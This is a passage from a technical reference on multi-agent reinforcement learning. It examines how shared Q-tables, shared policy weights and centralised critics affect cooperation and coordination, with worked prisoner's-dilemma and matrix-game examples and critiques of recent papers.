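The initial estimate of 6 for cooperating after DD is too high for an agent acting alone. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth only 4.8. But because both agents act on the overestimate and cooperate in the same round, each gets 3.6.

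With separate tables this could easily fail. Suppose B's table started with a higher value for defection, so only A cooperates in round 3. A gets 1.8, and if its table gives the next state a value of 5, its estimate for cooperating falls from 6 to 5.4. A goes back to defecting. Repeated failures would push the estimate towards 4.8, below the 5 that constant defection yields. However, two separate tables with identical starting values would follow the same path as one shared table if neither agent explored. Sharing matters here because it makes the agents change their behaviour at the same time.

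### Exploration, memory and separate tables

An agent that never explores cannot discover that defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 3.8. Once agents explore, memory becomes important. Without memory, the table has one value for cooperating and one for defecting. A shared table could still reach cooperation with no exploration, by the same kind of overestimate. But if one agent then tried defecting, it would gain 0.2 and its partner would not respond. The value of defecting would rise towards 3.8 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.2, above the 9 for cooperating, and both agents would eventually switch to it. With one round of memory, Pavlov's punishment keeps the value of defecting at 8.24, which is below 9.

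Bertrand and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Banchio and Mantegazza that is consistent with this. In the memoryless game, averaged Q-learning always has an equilibrium where defection has the higher value. For some settings, it also has one where cooperation and defection have equal values, which gives partial cooperation. It has no equilibrium where cooperation has the higher value.

The second theorem covers agents that take their non-greedy action with a small probability ε. If the starting conditions hold and both ε and the step size are small enough, the agents reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with high probability. Lose-shift is the policy in rounds 3 and 4 of the example, where agents cooperate after mutual defection and defect after any other outcome. Two lose-shift agents defect in half of all rounds and average 2.8, so the theorem does not guarantee lasting cooperation.

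Exploration also weakens Pavlov. By the paper's formula, Pavlov's advantage over defecting after CC falls from 0.76 with no exploration to about 0.12 at ε = 0.2, and disappears only at about ε = 0.26. None of the runs at ε = 0.2 learned to cooperate, while those with less exploration and smaller steps cooperated more often. Random variation can easily reverse an advantage as small as 0.12, which is a likelier explanation for the failures at ε = 0.2 than Bertrand and colleagues' claim that Pavlov no longer solves the equation there.

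Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) reason similarly in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, which studies two agents with separate tables, one round of memory and constant exploration. Such agents keep moving between strategies indefinitely, so the researchers measured how much time they spent in each pair of strategies. They predicted that a pair would last longer if the best action led the alternative by a wide margin, because chance would then be less likely to reverse the order. In their simulations, a boundary based on this idea predicted well whether defection would dominate, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect classification.

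The same idea applies to the payoffs above. Under constant defection, defecting leads cooperating by 0.2 at any level of exploration. Pavlov's lead exceeds 0.2 only when ε is below 1/6, so cooperation should be the more stable outcome below that level and defection above it.

Meylahn and Schäfer found that cooperative strategies can dominate without a shared table, so sharing is not necessary for cooperation between Q-learners with memory. Bertrand and colleagues say that self-play is crucial to their proofs, but cite earlier simulations in which separate learners cooperated most of the time. Sharing makes learning predictable enough to prove that it leads to cooperation. Neither paper compares shared and separate tables under otherwise identical conditions, so they do not show how much sharing adds to cooperation.

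Ordinary training can produce starting conditions similar to these. Bertrand and colleagues first trained a small neural network against a partner that acted at random, then let it play against itself while they reduced ε from 0.5 to 0.01. Over five runs, the network usually moved from constant defection to Pavlov. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the estimated value of every action is higher than it would be against a defector. With the payoffs and discount above, the value of defecting is 7.25 and the value of cooperating is 7.05. These values break two of the theorem's conditions, but working through the updates by hand without exploration still leads to mutual cooperation, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

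### Nine hundred agents with one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger group of 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid whose opposite edges join, so each agent has four neighbours. In each round, an agent chooses one action, plays it against all four neighbours, and receives the average of its four payoffs.

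Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1 + D and a lone cooperator gets −D, so in a single game defecting yields D more whatever the other player does. The researchers varied D, the dilemma strength, from 0.10 to 0.40. In a two-player version without exploration, Pavlov would need a discount factor above D to sustain cooperation, and they used 0.99. On the grid, though, an agent cannot punish one neighbour without also defecting against the other three.

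All the agents share one deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the Q-table. Its five binary inputs are the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours. One store holds the whole population's latest 90,000 experiences, enough for 100 rounds, and the network trains on random batches drawn from it. Each experience pairs an agent's action with that agent's own reward, so rewards are not pooled.

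The agents explore by a softmax rule, which makes actions with higher values more likely. A temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 rounds of training and defined exploration strength as its average over the first half of training. They then stopped training and measured cooperation over 5,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.10. Each result averages 30 runs with different random seeds.

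Cooperation stayed high with little exploration, even when the payoffs favoured defection. It fell smoothly as either exploration or dilemma strength increased. The decline with exploration also appeared on 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 grids, and with different network sizes, experience stores, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers. Larger networks and experience stores raised cooperation when exploration was low but did not prevent the decline.

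At a dilemma strength of 0.25, the difference between the network's values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The values stayed within a normal range, so training had not broken down numerically. Under the softmax rule, equal values would make an agent cooperate half the time. At a temperature of 0.10, a cooperation rate of 10 per cent requires the value for defecting to be about 0.22 higher than the value for cooperating, so the network must still have given defection a higher value wherever cooperation was that rare.

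Weng and Lee also ran what they describe as a greedy evaluation, to rule out random choices during measurement as the cause. But they set the temperature to 1, which under their own rule makes choices more random than 0.10 does, so the check doesn't show what greedy agents would do.

### Is the shared representation to blame?

Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the network's internal representation. They argue that 900 agents in different situations send conflicting signals to one network, which cannot keep cooperative and defecting behaviour apart. As evidence, they plotted the hidden layer's activity and found that it became more diffuse under strong exploration. A score for how well this activity splits into two clusters rose at intermediate exploration and then fell, though they note that the score does not measure how well the network separates the two actions.

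The network's input is a more serious limitation than its size. Four cooperating neighbours might be a stable cluster late in training or a coincidence early on, and the network has to give both cases the same value. Its size is unlikely to be the problem, because five binary inputs allow only 32 different observations, and with two actions the network has to learn only 64 values. A small table could hold them all exactly, and a hidden layer of 96 units should be large enough to represent them too.

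In their next experiment, they added the current temperature, a signal of training progress, or both to every agent's input, without changing the rewards or the learning algorithm. The temperature alone raised cooperation somewhat at low and intermediate exploration but left it below the original level when exploration was strong. The progress signal alone helped a lot, but only in a narrow intermediate range of exploration. With both signals, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased. Together, the signals probably let the network separate values learned during noisy early play from those that apply later.

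The experiment shows that better inputs can protect cooperation without any change in rewards. It doesn't show whether sharing helps or harms cooperation, because all four versions used a shared network.

Weng and Lee also argue that incentives cannot explain the decline, because it occurs even when the payoffs stay fixed. But exploration can change which policy earns the highest return under fixed payoffs. In the two-player example, random moves by the partner reduced Pavlov's advantage even though the table represented every value exactly. So shrinking value differences don't prove that the representation is faulty. Defection may have become the better choice for an agent whose neighbours often acted at random. The two-player calculation can't settle what happened on the grid, because it assumes constant exploration, whereas Weng and Lee reduced exploration during training.

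### Ten networks instead of one

To test whether sharing caused the decline, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Each agent had four neighbours, of which on average only about 0.4 belonged to its group. If sharing a single network was the cause, the groups should have been less sensitive to exploration.

For each level of exploration, the researchers looked for the strongest dilemma at which cooperation stayed above a set level. With one network, this threshold fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. The researchers conclude that grouping consistently eases the collapse.

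However, the comparison required a cooperation level of 0.55 for the single network and only 0.15 for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee say that this does not matter, since they are comparing trends, but a smaller decline from a much lower level doesn't mean that grouping protects cooperation. Agents that all shared one network cooperated more than agents split among ten networks.

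The partial recovery could also have come from agents choosing more randomly. Agents that choose at random cooperate 50 per cent of the time, so a group that had mostly defected would cooperate more as its choices became more random, even without a cooperative strategy. This could have happened if strong exploration shrank the value differences in the groups as it did in the single network, but the paper reports those differences only for the single network.

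The higher cooperation under full sharing is hard to attribute to sharing itself, because each group's network learned from 90 agents instead of 900 and so had a tenth of the experience per round. Weng and Lee describe the groups as a midpoint between fully shared and fully independent learning, but they did not test a version in which every agent had its own network.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) gave each of 32 agents its own network, but in a different setting. The agents played randomly chosen neighbours on various graphs and saw only the opponent's last action. Agents in densely connected graphs mostly ended in mutual defection. In graphs built from a ring with some links rewired at random, mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, and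 rose above 90 per cent in some graphs when it was shorter than 3. Widespread defection therefore does not require a shared network, but the payoffs, population and matching differ too much for these figures to replace the missing comparison between shared and separate networks.

The arrangement of neighbours also affected cooperation in the shared-network experiments, though Weng and Lee report the effect inconsistently. They state in the abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their results the random network, where everyone has four neighbours, produced almost the same level of cooperation as the grid. Only the small-world network, which adds long-distance links to mostly local ones, had low cooperation at every level of exploration.

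Path length cannot explain this difference, because paths in a random network of 900 agents are much shorter than on the grid. The input format might explain the low cooperation in the small-world network, where agents have four neighbours only on average. If some agents had more or fewer, their situation would not fit an input designed for exactly four.

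## Shared policy weights under a common reward

When every agent receives the same reward, it no longer matters whether an update credits that reward to one agent's actions or to everyone's. Replacing R_A and R_B in the earlier pseudocode with a common reward R gives these two updates:

- own-action: R · (logp_A + logp_B)
- total: 2R · (logp_A + logp_B)

Both move the shared weights in the same direction, and the factor of 2 changes only the step size.

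Agents with a common reward have no conflicting interests, so if they earn more with shared policy weights than with separate ones, sharing has helped them learn faster or coordinate better.

### How sharing can help

The simplest benefit of sharing weights is that each network trains on more data. If ten agents play a 100-step game, separate networks each train on 100 observations and actions, while a shared network trains on all 1,000. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, note that their training batches grow with the number of agents for this reason. Ten agents in one game are less informative than ten separate games because they experience the same events, but anything one agent discovers becomes available to all of them.

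Sharing also means storing and training one network instead of ten. This saves memory and computation but does not by itself improve the agents' play.

A less obvious benefit of shared weights is that partners change together. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of what can go wrong when partners change separately. Two agents each choose a number, and both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training adjusts the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the initial expected reward is about −0.06.

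The first agent does better by raising its mean because its partner's is positive, and the second does better by lowering its mean because its partner's is negative. If only one agent moved its mean by 1, the largest step allowed in the example, the expected reward would rise to about 0.19. If both do, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to about −0.56.

Two agents that share one policy always have the same mean, m, so their means cannot end up on opposite sides of zero, and their expected reward is m². Small steps also avoid the problem, since the reward would have risen if both agents had moved by less than 0.5. Sharing is therefore most useful here when updates are large.

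### The early benchmarks

Yu and colleagues tested weight sharing in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights scripted opponents. They trained MAPPO with one policy and one critic for the whole team, and again with a separate policy and critic for each agent. The table gives median win rates over six random seeds for five of their ten maps.

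| Map | Shared networks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |

Sharing weights made almost no difference on the easiest map but a very large difference on the hardest. The comparison changed the critics along with the policies, so it does not establish how much of the gap came from sharing the policy.

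Separate policies can also win hard battles. Kuba and colleagues' HATRPO and HAPPO algorithms give each agent its own policy but train a single critic for the team. The algorithms update agents one at a time, and each update accounts for the changes already made to the others. On three SMAC maps, two rated hard and one "super-hard", both algorithms and MAPPO reached a 100 per cent win rate. The low scores in the table are therefore probably due to how MAPPO trains separate networks rather than to a limit of separate networks in general.

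Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, running nine algorithms on 25 fully cooperative tasks with and without shared weights. For each algorithm and task, they took the best average return reached during training, scaled it, and averaged the results within each environment. Sharing raised this average in all four of the larger environments but not in the matrix games. The researchers caution that the differences in the averages do not seem statistically significant, although some differences for particular algorithms and tasks do.

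The gains tended to be larger where rewards were rarer, which Papoudakis and colleagues attribute to the larger number of experiences that train a shared network. In their warehouse task, for example, robots earn a reward only when one of them delivers a requested shelf, which requires a long sequence of correct actions. With separate networks, every robot receives the reward for a lucky delivery, but only one network trains on the actions that earned it. The others train on whatever their robots were doing at the time. With a shared network, the successful sequence helps train the policy of every robot.

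Agents have less to gain from pooling in the matrix games, because the observation never changes. The best outcomes also require the two agents to choose different actions. In the "climbing" game, doing so could earn them 11 a round, or 275 over 25 rounds. With shared weights, most algorithms earned 175, which is the return when both agents always choose a safer middle action worth 7. Sharing may have made it harder for the agents to choose differently, but the game would be difficult for separate learners too, because the agents can lose 30 points when only one of them chooses the right action.

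### Sharing becomes the default

By 2025, sharing policy weights had become a standard setting that researchers seldom tested. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier benchmark to harder tasks and newer algorithms. All eleven algorithms except HAPPO shared policy weights, so the study doesn't compare any algorithm with and without sharing.

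In three large foraging tasks with five to eight agents, MAPPO, which shares weights, scored between 0.41 and 0.57, while HAPPO, which does not, scored zero. HAPPO did better in two warehouse tasks with four robots, earning 24.1 against 17.1 in one and 9.7 against 4.1 in the other. Rewards are rare in both environments, so rare rewards alone do not guarantee an advantage from sharing weights. The two algorithms also differ in how they update their policies, which could account for either result.

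Sharing weights can even make HAPPO worse. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports tests of several algorithms with shared weights on three SMAC maps. HAPPO's results varied the most on every map, and some of its runs on MMM2 failed to converge. The paper's own method, which also updates agents in sequence but is designed to reduce variance, remained stable on all three.

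HAPPO probably has trouble with shared weights because it updates agents one at a time, and each update assumes that the agents already updated will not change again. When the weights are shared, every later update changes those agents too. The value of sharing therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task.

### When agents must act differently

Kuba and colleagues also constructed a game where sharing fails badly even though the agents have identical interests. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. They all receive 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time if the first half always choose 0 and the second half always choose 1.

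Now suppose that all agents share one policy, which chooses 0 with probability θ. The game has only one state and the agents have no other information to tell them apart, so θ is the same for all of them. Each rewarded combination has n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, and there are two such combinations. The expected reward is

J(θ) = 2 θ^(n/2) (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The expected reward is largest when θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The best shared policy therefore chooses at random, and its expected reward halves with each additional agent.

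The exponential decline depends on the reward going to two specific combinations. If any even split earned the reward, a shared policy would still do best by choosing at random, but it would succeed far more often:

| Number of agents | Success if only the two specified splits count | Success if any even split counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 17.6% |

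With two agents, this is the XOR game discussed earlier. The same obstacle kept agents with shared weights from dividing the roles in chicken.

The result compares the best possible policies, not the ones that training would find. Twenty agents that start by choosing at random will receive a reward about once in 524,000 games, whether or not they share weights. Separate policies could represent a perfect solution, but they would rarely receive a reward from which to learn it.

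Kuba and colleagues looked for the same effect in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, such as a leg. Adding shared weights to HATRPO made training more variable and the final policies worse, more so with six agents than with two. They connect this result to their game, but sharing weights also breaks an assumption that both HATRPO and HAPPO rely on when updating agents one at a time. The experiment covers only two tasks and can't separate these two possible causes.

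Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner comparison in *HyperMARL*. They designed two common-reward games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. Agents saw everyone's previous actions and learned with a basic policy-gradient method. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds. "Shared + ID" means the shared network also received the agent's index.

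| Agents | Different actions: separate | Different: shared | Different: shared + ID | Same action: separate | Same: shared | Same: shared + ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Sixteen agents with shared weights did perfectly in a game where they had to match, but almost completely failed in one where they had to differ. Agents with separate weights showed nearly the opposite pattern. The agents' interests were fully aligned in both games, so a researcher who tested only the matching game might wrongly conclude that sharing weights makes agents cooperative.

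### Letting agents with shared weights differ

An identity input, such as an agent index, should in principle let a shared network solve the game of zeros and ones. Papoudakis and colleagues gave every shared network such an input, and the agents' observations in SMAC also include an identity. Both early benchmarks therefore tested networks that could treat agents differently, which is a weaker form of sharing than a single policy that cannot distinguish between agents.

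An identity input often isn't enough. In the table above, it raised the reward for 16 agents only from 0.06 to 0.13 when they had to act differently, and it nearly halved their reward when they had to match. Tessera and colleagues attribute the small gain to conflicts between the agents' updates. If two agents see the same thing but should respond differently, one agent's experience strengthens the connection from that observation to an action while the other's weakens it.

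To check this, they compared the directions of the agents' gradients. The gradients tended to oppose each other when the network received both the agent's observation and its identity. When the network received only the identity, the gradients were nearly independent and the agents earned more reward, despite having less information. Removing observations isn't a practical remedy, because most tasks require agents to respond to what they observe.

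HyperMARL instead uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. It takes an agent's identity as input and produces that agent's policy weights, and the resulting policy then processes the observation. In the simplest version, agent i's weights are

θᵢ = Wᵢ + b

Every agent's experience trains b, but only agent i's experience trains Wᵢ. Without b, this is equivalent to training a separate network for each agent. A larger version passes a learned description of each agent through several shared layers, so agents can have more or less in common as the task requires.

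In a four-agent task that required different roles, HyperMARL performed as well as separate networks, while ordinary weight sharing with an agent identity input performed poorly. HyperMARL was also competitive with other methods across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. However, its larger version adds trainable weights, which loses some of the savings from sharing.

Other methods share only some of the weights. Kaleidoscope learns a mask for each agent that selects which shared weights the agent uses, and adds a term to the training objective that encourages differences between agents. Such a term can hurt performance on tasks that require close coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested EOI, which adds a reward for individuality to the MAA2C algorithm. In a foraging task with seven agents, MAA2C alone scored 0.71 and EOI scored 0.04. In a warehouse task with two robots, EOI scored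 6.6 and MAA2C scored 2.3, though EOI's results varied widely. Rewarding difference also changes what the agents learn to pursue, so a method like this could not isolate the effect of architecture in a mixed-motive game.

Another option is to divide the agents into groups, each with its own network. Two networks would be enough for the game of zeros and ones, with any number of agents, if each half had its own. If a group included agents from both halves, its members would again have to choose at random.

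Finding the right groups is the difficult part. SePS sorts agents into clusters before the main training. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes HetDPS, which regularly measures how much the agents differ during training and regroups them. It can start with all agents sharing one network or with none sharing. The paper contrasts HetDPS with MADPS, which groups agents only by differences in their policies. That criterion could be misleading if the agents began with one shared network, since they might behave alike only because sharing prevented them from specialising.

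These remedies are worthwhile only if the task sufficiently rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) points out that earlier studies of how to produce diversity assumed their tasks would benefit from it. The paper's HetGPS algorithm searches for such tasks by adjusting an environment's design so that teams whose agents have different policies do well and teams whose agents have identical policies do badly.

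## Centralised and shared critics

Agents with separate policies can still share a critic. During training, the critic supplies a number that scales each policy update, and the designer can discard the critic afterwards. Because the critic does not choose actions, it can affect cooperation only through those updates, so it matters whose rewards its predictions include.

In one step of centralised training with decentralised execution, h_i is agent i's history of observations and actions, and h is the histories of all agents together.

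```
1. each agent i draws an action a_i from its policy π_i( · | h_i)
2. the environment returns rewards and new observations
3. the critic improves its predictions, using any information in the simulator
4. each policy updates:  θ_i ← θ_i + α · A_i · ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)
```

The advantage A_i estimates how much better agent i's action turned out than its usual behaviour. The critic may use every agent's history to calculate A_i, but the policy in line 1 receives only agent i's own history, h_i.

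### What a critic sees and what it predicts

Designers often describe a critic as "centralised" without specifying which rewards it predicts. These are separate choices:

| Design | What the critic sees | What it predicts | Where rewards are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local critic | One agent's history | That agent's reward | Nowhere |
| Centralised critic per agent (MADDPG) | All histories and actions | That agent's reward | Nowhere |
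| One critic on a common reward (MAPPO, COMA) | All histories, sometimes actions | The common reward | In the reward, before training |
| Value decomposition (VDN) | One agent's history for each part | Parts that add up to the common return | In the reward and the summed prediction |
| One critic for all individual returns | Varies | Each agent's return, or an average | Possibly in the bootstrapped predictions |

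**A centralised critic for each agent.** Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) in 2017. It allows agents to have different rewards, which is why, as Amato explains, it trains a separate critic for each. Agent i's critic Q_i receives every agent's history and action, and training moves its prediction towards

y_i = r_i + γ Q_i(h′, a′)

where h′ and a′ are the next histories and actions. The only reward in this target is agent i's own. Each policy, μ_i, outputs a continuous action such as a steering angle, and training follows the slope of Q_i with respect to that action:

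∇J_i = E[ ∇μ_i(h_i) · ∂Q_i(h, a)/∂a_i ]

The other agents' actions are inputs to Q_i, but the update holds them fixed, so MADDPG follows the own-action gradient.

This could change if the agents also share policy weights and the code recomputes every agent's action from those weights, letting the gradient flow through all the actions. Training would then follow the total gradient. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the probability of cooperating as the continuous action, the agents would learn to cooperate even with the same critic and rewards.

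**One critic on a common reward.** In its usual form, MAPPO trains one critic V on the team's reward r and gives every agent the same advantage. In the simplest version this is

A = r + γ V(h′) − V(h)

MAPPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses one critic too, but calculates a separate advantage for each agent:

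A_i = Q(h, a) − Σ π_i(b | h_i) Q(h, b, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, with the other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, held fixed. If the team earned 10 and would have earned 10 whatever agent i did, A_i is zero. COMA thus addresses the credit-assignment problem, but it still trains the agents on the team's reward.

A designer who applies either method to a mixed-motive game has to decide what r means. If r is the sum of all payoffs, the game becomes fully cooperative. If r is each agent's own payoff, the game stays the same, but one critic has to predict several different returns, as in the last design in the table.

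**Value decomposition.** Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, started from a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent does the work and another learns to do little. VDN trains the agents' separate action values, Q_i, together by minimising

( r + γ Σ max Q_i(h_i′, a_i′) − Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) )²

Each agent then picks the action with the highest value under its own Q_i. Amato points out that an individual Q_i need not predict any particular return, because training constrains only the sum. QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one agent's value increases.

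Suppose VDN trains on the summed payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and all four outcomes are equally common in the training data. VDN's best-fitting values for each agent are then 2 points higher for cooperating than for defecting. If each agent's values are instead trained separately on its own payoffs from the same data, they are 1.5 points lower for cooperating. The agents cooperate under VDN because B's payoff is part of the error that trains A's values.

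**One critic for all individual returns.** Here the designer fits one network to every agent's experience but leaves the rewards separate. If x_i is the critic's input when it evaluates agent i, the target is

y_i = r_i + γ V(x_i′)

V can predict different returns for different agents only if x_i identifies the agent, or at least the position it is in. Weng and Lee's shared network takes the agent's own last action as a separate input, so it can predict different returns for a defector surrounded by cooperators and a cooperator surrounded by defectors. A critic that receives only a picture of the whole board must predict the same return for both.

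### More information, same incentive

Guo and colleagues suggest that MAPPO's centralised critic encourages prosocial behaviour, but this is hard to reconcile with a theorem about how such critics affect the policy gradient. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised and local critics give the same expected policy gradient once their predictions are accurate. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller proof in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, under assumptions closer to standard practice.

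The proof has two steps. A local critic sees only h_i and a_i, so its correct prediction is the average of what a centralised critic would predict across everything the other agents might have seen and done:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

The policy update multiplies this value by ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i), which also depends only on h_i and a_i. The expected update is therefore the same whether the averaging happens inside the critic or over many policy updates. The centralised critic can distinguish situations that the local critic cannot, but the policy cannot use that information to select an action.

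Lyu and colleagues state the theorem for a common reward, but neither step of the proof requires one. If Q instead predicts the return from agent i's own reward, given all the histories and actions, the local prediction is still the average of the centralised one. The policy also still depends only on h_i, so the two gradients remain equal.

Suppose B cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. A's centralised critic predicts 3 or 0 when A cooperates, depending on B's action, and 5 or 1 when A defects. These average to 1.5 and 3, the same values a local critic would learn, so A learns to defect with either critic. The centralised critic observes B's action but predicts only A's payoff.

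If agents with a centralised critic do cooperate more than agents with local critics, there must be another explanation. The critic may predict a common reward, or one of the two critics may be inaccurate. Inaccuracy matters in practice because critics learn while the policies are changing. A centralised critic that learned faster might help with the short-sighted part of a dilemma, but it could just as easily help agents learn to defect faster where defection earns more reward.

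### Failures with a common reward

A centralised critic does not guarantee good teamwork even when every agent has the same reward. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell. The last column gives the average reward for each of agent 1's actions if agent 2 chooses at random.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 | Average |
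|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Action 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The agents get the highest reward when both choose action 1, but choosing it with an untrained partner often gives a low reward. Action 3 also has the highest average reward for agent 2, so both agents move towards it. Once both choose action 3 nearly all the time, an agent gains by switching to action 1 only if its partner chooses action 1 more than 5 times in 16. Lyu and colleagues call this a shadowed equilibrium, because a partner's current behaviour hides the value of a good action.

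A centralised critic can learn every payoff in the table, including the 11. But when it trains agent 1's policy, the update for action 1 still averages the payoffs 11, −30 and 0 across agent 2's actions. In 50 runs per method, agents with local critics and agents with a centralised critic both converged on the outcome worth 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the outcome worth 11, because it could directly raise the probability of that pair of actions. A separate policy can raise only the probability of its own agent's action.

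More elaborate credit assignment does not remove the problem. When both agents choose actions at random, COMA's advantage for agent 1 averages about −2.9 for action 1 and 7.1 for action 3. Subtracting the baseline shifts the average payoffs of all three actions by the same amount, so their order stays the same. VDN would also favour action 3 if it learned from data in which every joint action was equally frequent, because the best-fitting sum of the agents' values ranks each agent's actions by average payoff.

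Lyu and colleagues found a similar failure in Move Box, a grid world where two agents must push a heavy box together. They earn 100 for delivering it to a distant target and 10 for delivering it to a nearby one. Heading for the distant target is worthwhile only if the partner does the same. Agents with local critics and agents with a history-based centralised critic both ended up delivering the box to the nearby target. No agent in either game could gain by making the other worse off, so these were failures to coordinate.

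### Noisier updates

Centralised and local critics produce the same policy updates on average, but individual updates can differ. Lyu and colleagues proved that, when the critics are accurate, the policy gradient varies at least as much with a centralised critic as with a local one.

In the Morning Game, one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Both receive a reward of 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 otherwise. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5 in every update. A centralised critic values cereal at 3 or 0 and pickles at 1 or 0, depending on the drink. Both critics give cereal the higher value on average, but with the centralised critic, the size of each update to the first agent depends partly on the second agent's choice, which the first agent doesn't control.

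The same happens when agents have different observations. In another example, each agent tries to match an observation that only its partner can see. The team earns 10 if both succeed, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. A local critic correctly predicts 0 every time. A centralised critic sees whether the guesses were right, so it predicts −10, 0 or 10, with a variance of 50. This extra variation can't help either agent guess better.

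In most of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, including StarCraft battles, centralised and decentralised critics led to similar performance. The centralised critic was less reliable in three navigation tasks, and it performed worse in a target-catching task when the researchers enlarged the grid to 12 by 12. It also did worse in Dec-Tiger, where two agents face two doors, one with treasure behind it and one with a tiger. The agents can listen for the tiger before opening a door, but they are penalised heavily for opening different ones. With a centralised critic, they stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door. This avoided the largest penalty, but it meant they couldn't reliably find the treasure.

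Centralised critics can also learn more stable predictions than local critics, an advantage the variance theorem leaves out. A local critic must average over partners whose behaviour keeps changing, so it often learns from outdated information about them, whereas a centralised critic receives the partners' actions as input. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between error in the critic and noise in the policy updates, and expect neither type to be best in every task.

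### When a critic leaves something out

The equal-gradient theorem applies only to critics that condition on the agents' histories. Many centralised critics instead receive the environment's state, such as the tiger's location, because it is shorter than a history and usually easier to learn from. Lyu and colleagues proved that using the state instead of histories can bias the policy gradient.

Dec-Tiger shows how a critic that receives only the state can be biased. Listening adds to the agents' observation histories but doesn't move the tiger. A critic that receives only the tiger's location assigns the same value to a well-informed pair of agents and an uninformed one, so it gives listening no credit for the information gained. A critic that receives both the state and the histories avoids this bias, though its policy updates can be even more variable.

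Bias occasionally helped. In Move Box, agents with a state-based critic reached the target worth 100, while agents with the theoretically correct critics stayed at 10. But in a recycling task where large items require two agents, agents didn't learn to collect the large items with any of the critics. Lyu and colleagues found no general tendency for state-based critics to produce cooperation, and these tasks all had a common reward anyway.

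Leaving out the agent's identity could have a more predictable effect when rewards are individual, because the critic would then average the agents' returns.

### A critic that averages over agents

The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose two agents train on their own rewards and share one critic, V(s), which sees the state of the whole environment but not which agent it is evaluating. Each state comes with two training targets, one for each agent's return. The prediction that minimises the squared error is their average:

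V(s) = ½ [ V₁(s) + V₂(s) ]

If agent 1 bootstraps after one step, its policy is trained on the estimate r₁ + γ V(s′). The immediate reward r₁ is entirely agent 1's, but the predicted return V(s′) is half agent 1's and half agent 2's. The shared critic therefore pools part of the rewards, even though the designer kept them separate.

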